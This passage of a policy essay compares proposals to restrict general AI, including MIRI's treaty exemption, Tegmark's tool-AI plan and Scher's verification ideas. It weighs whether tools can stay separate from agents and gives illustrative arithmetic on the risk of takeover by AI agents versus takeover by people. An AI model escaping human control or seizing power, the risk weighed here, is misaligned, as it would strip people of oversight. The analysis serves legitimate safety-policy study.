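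| Scientist AI, trained at a very large scale | Yes, if the developer can show that people control it | Probably a tool, but subject to the limits on computation | No, unless the treaty body makes an exception |

MIRI's exemption depends on how general a system is and how much computation went into its training, not on whether it has goals. A very knowledgeable predictor without goals, like the one LawZero wants to build, would therefore face the same limits as an agent. This rule is cautious, but it is consistent with how easily people can turn a general planner into an agent. It also means a country could not get round the treaty by calling a general system a tool.

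The exemption would do little to prevent misuse. MegaSyn was a drug-discovery program, and the treaty would have encouraged it. Scher and colleagues say that their research restrictions target superintelligence and threats to inspection, so other laws would still have to cover weapons designed with narrow tools.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish applications from general research. In the draft *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that separating benign AI work from dangerous work is one of the challenges of verification, and suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to classify. Engineers who now design parts with general language models would be doing such hard-to-classify work if they wanted to train those models further.

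Tegmark's plan relies least on international agreement, which may be its weakest point. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Tegmark in effect replies that stopping is in each country's own interest, but this holds only if each government believes that the other side could not control what it built. MIRI's plan depends less on trust because it includes inspections, but Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

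### Why people disagree about how much separation helps

People who agree on most of these facts can still disagree a great deal about how much it helps to keep tools separate from agents, partly because they disagree about whether tools can do the work. Tegmark thinks that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI, and that AGI would add too little to justify the risk. Carlsmith is more cautious but gives him some support, pointing out that people have often wrongly assumed that an AI system would need the same abilities as a human to do the same task. Self-driving cars, for instance, manage with rather little of the broad understanding of the world that people might have expected driving to require.

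AISafety.info, by contrast, concludes that AI systems are unlikely to remain only tools. Its reasons are much like Gwern's, and it suggests that some tasks, such as difficult new research programmes, may be beyond tools altogether. If this is right, tools and agents will stay separate longest in areas such as bracket design, where an agent would add little, and separation will fail first in long research projects, where success is worth the most. Carlsmith's incentive premise would then hold even if excellent design tools were widespread.

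The rest of the disagreement is about which kind of takeover to fear more. A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought that much depended on whether losing control of AI was a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose one person puts the risk of a takeover by AI agents at 10% and by people using AI at 2%, and another holds the reverse. Both put the total risk at about 12%. If keeping design tools separate from agents halved the risk from agents and left the risk from people unchanged, the first person's total would fall to about 7%, but the second's only to about 11%. If better design tools also raised the risk from people from 10% to 11% in the second person's estimate, separation would not reduce that person's total at all.
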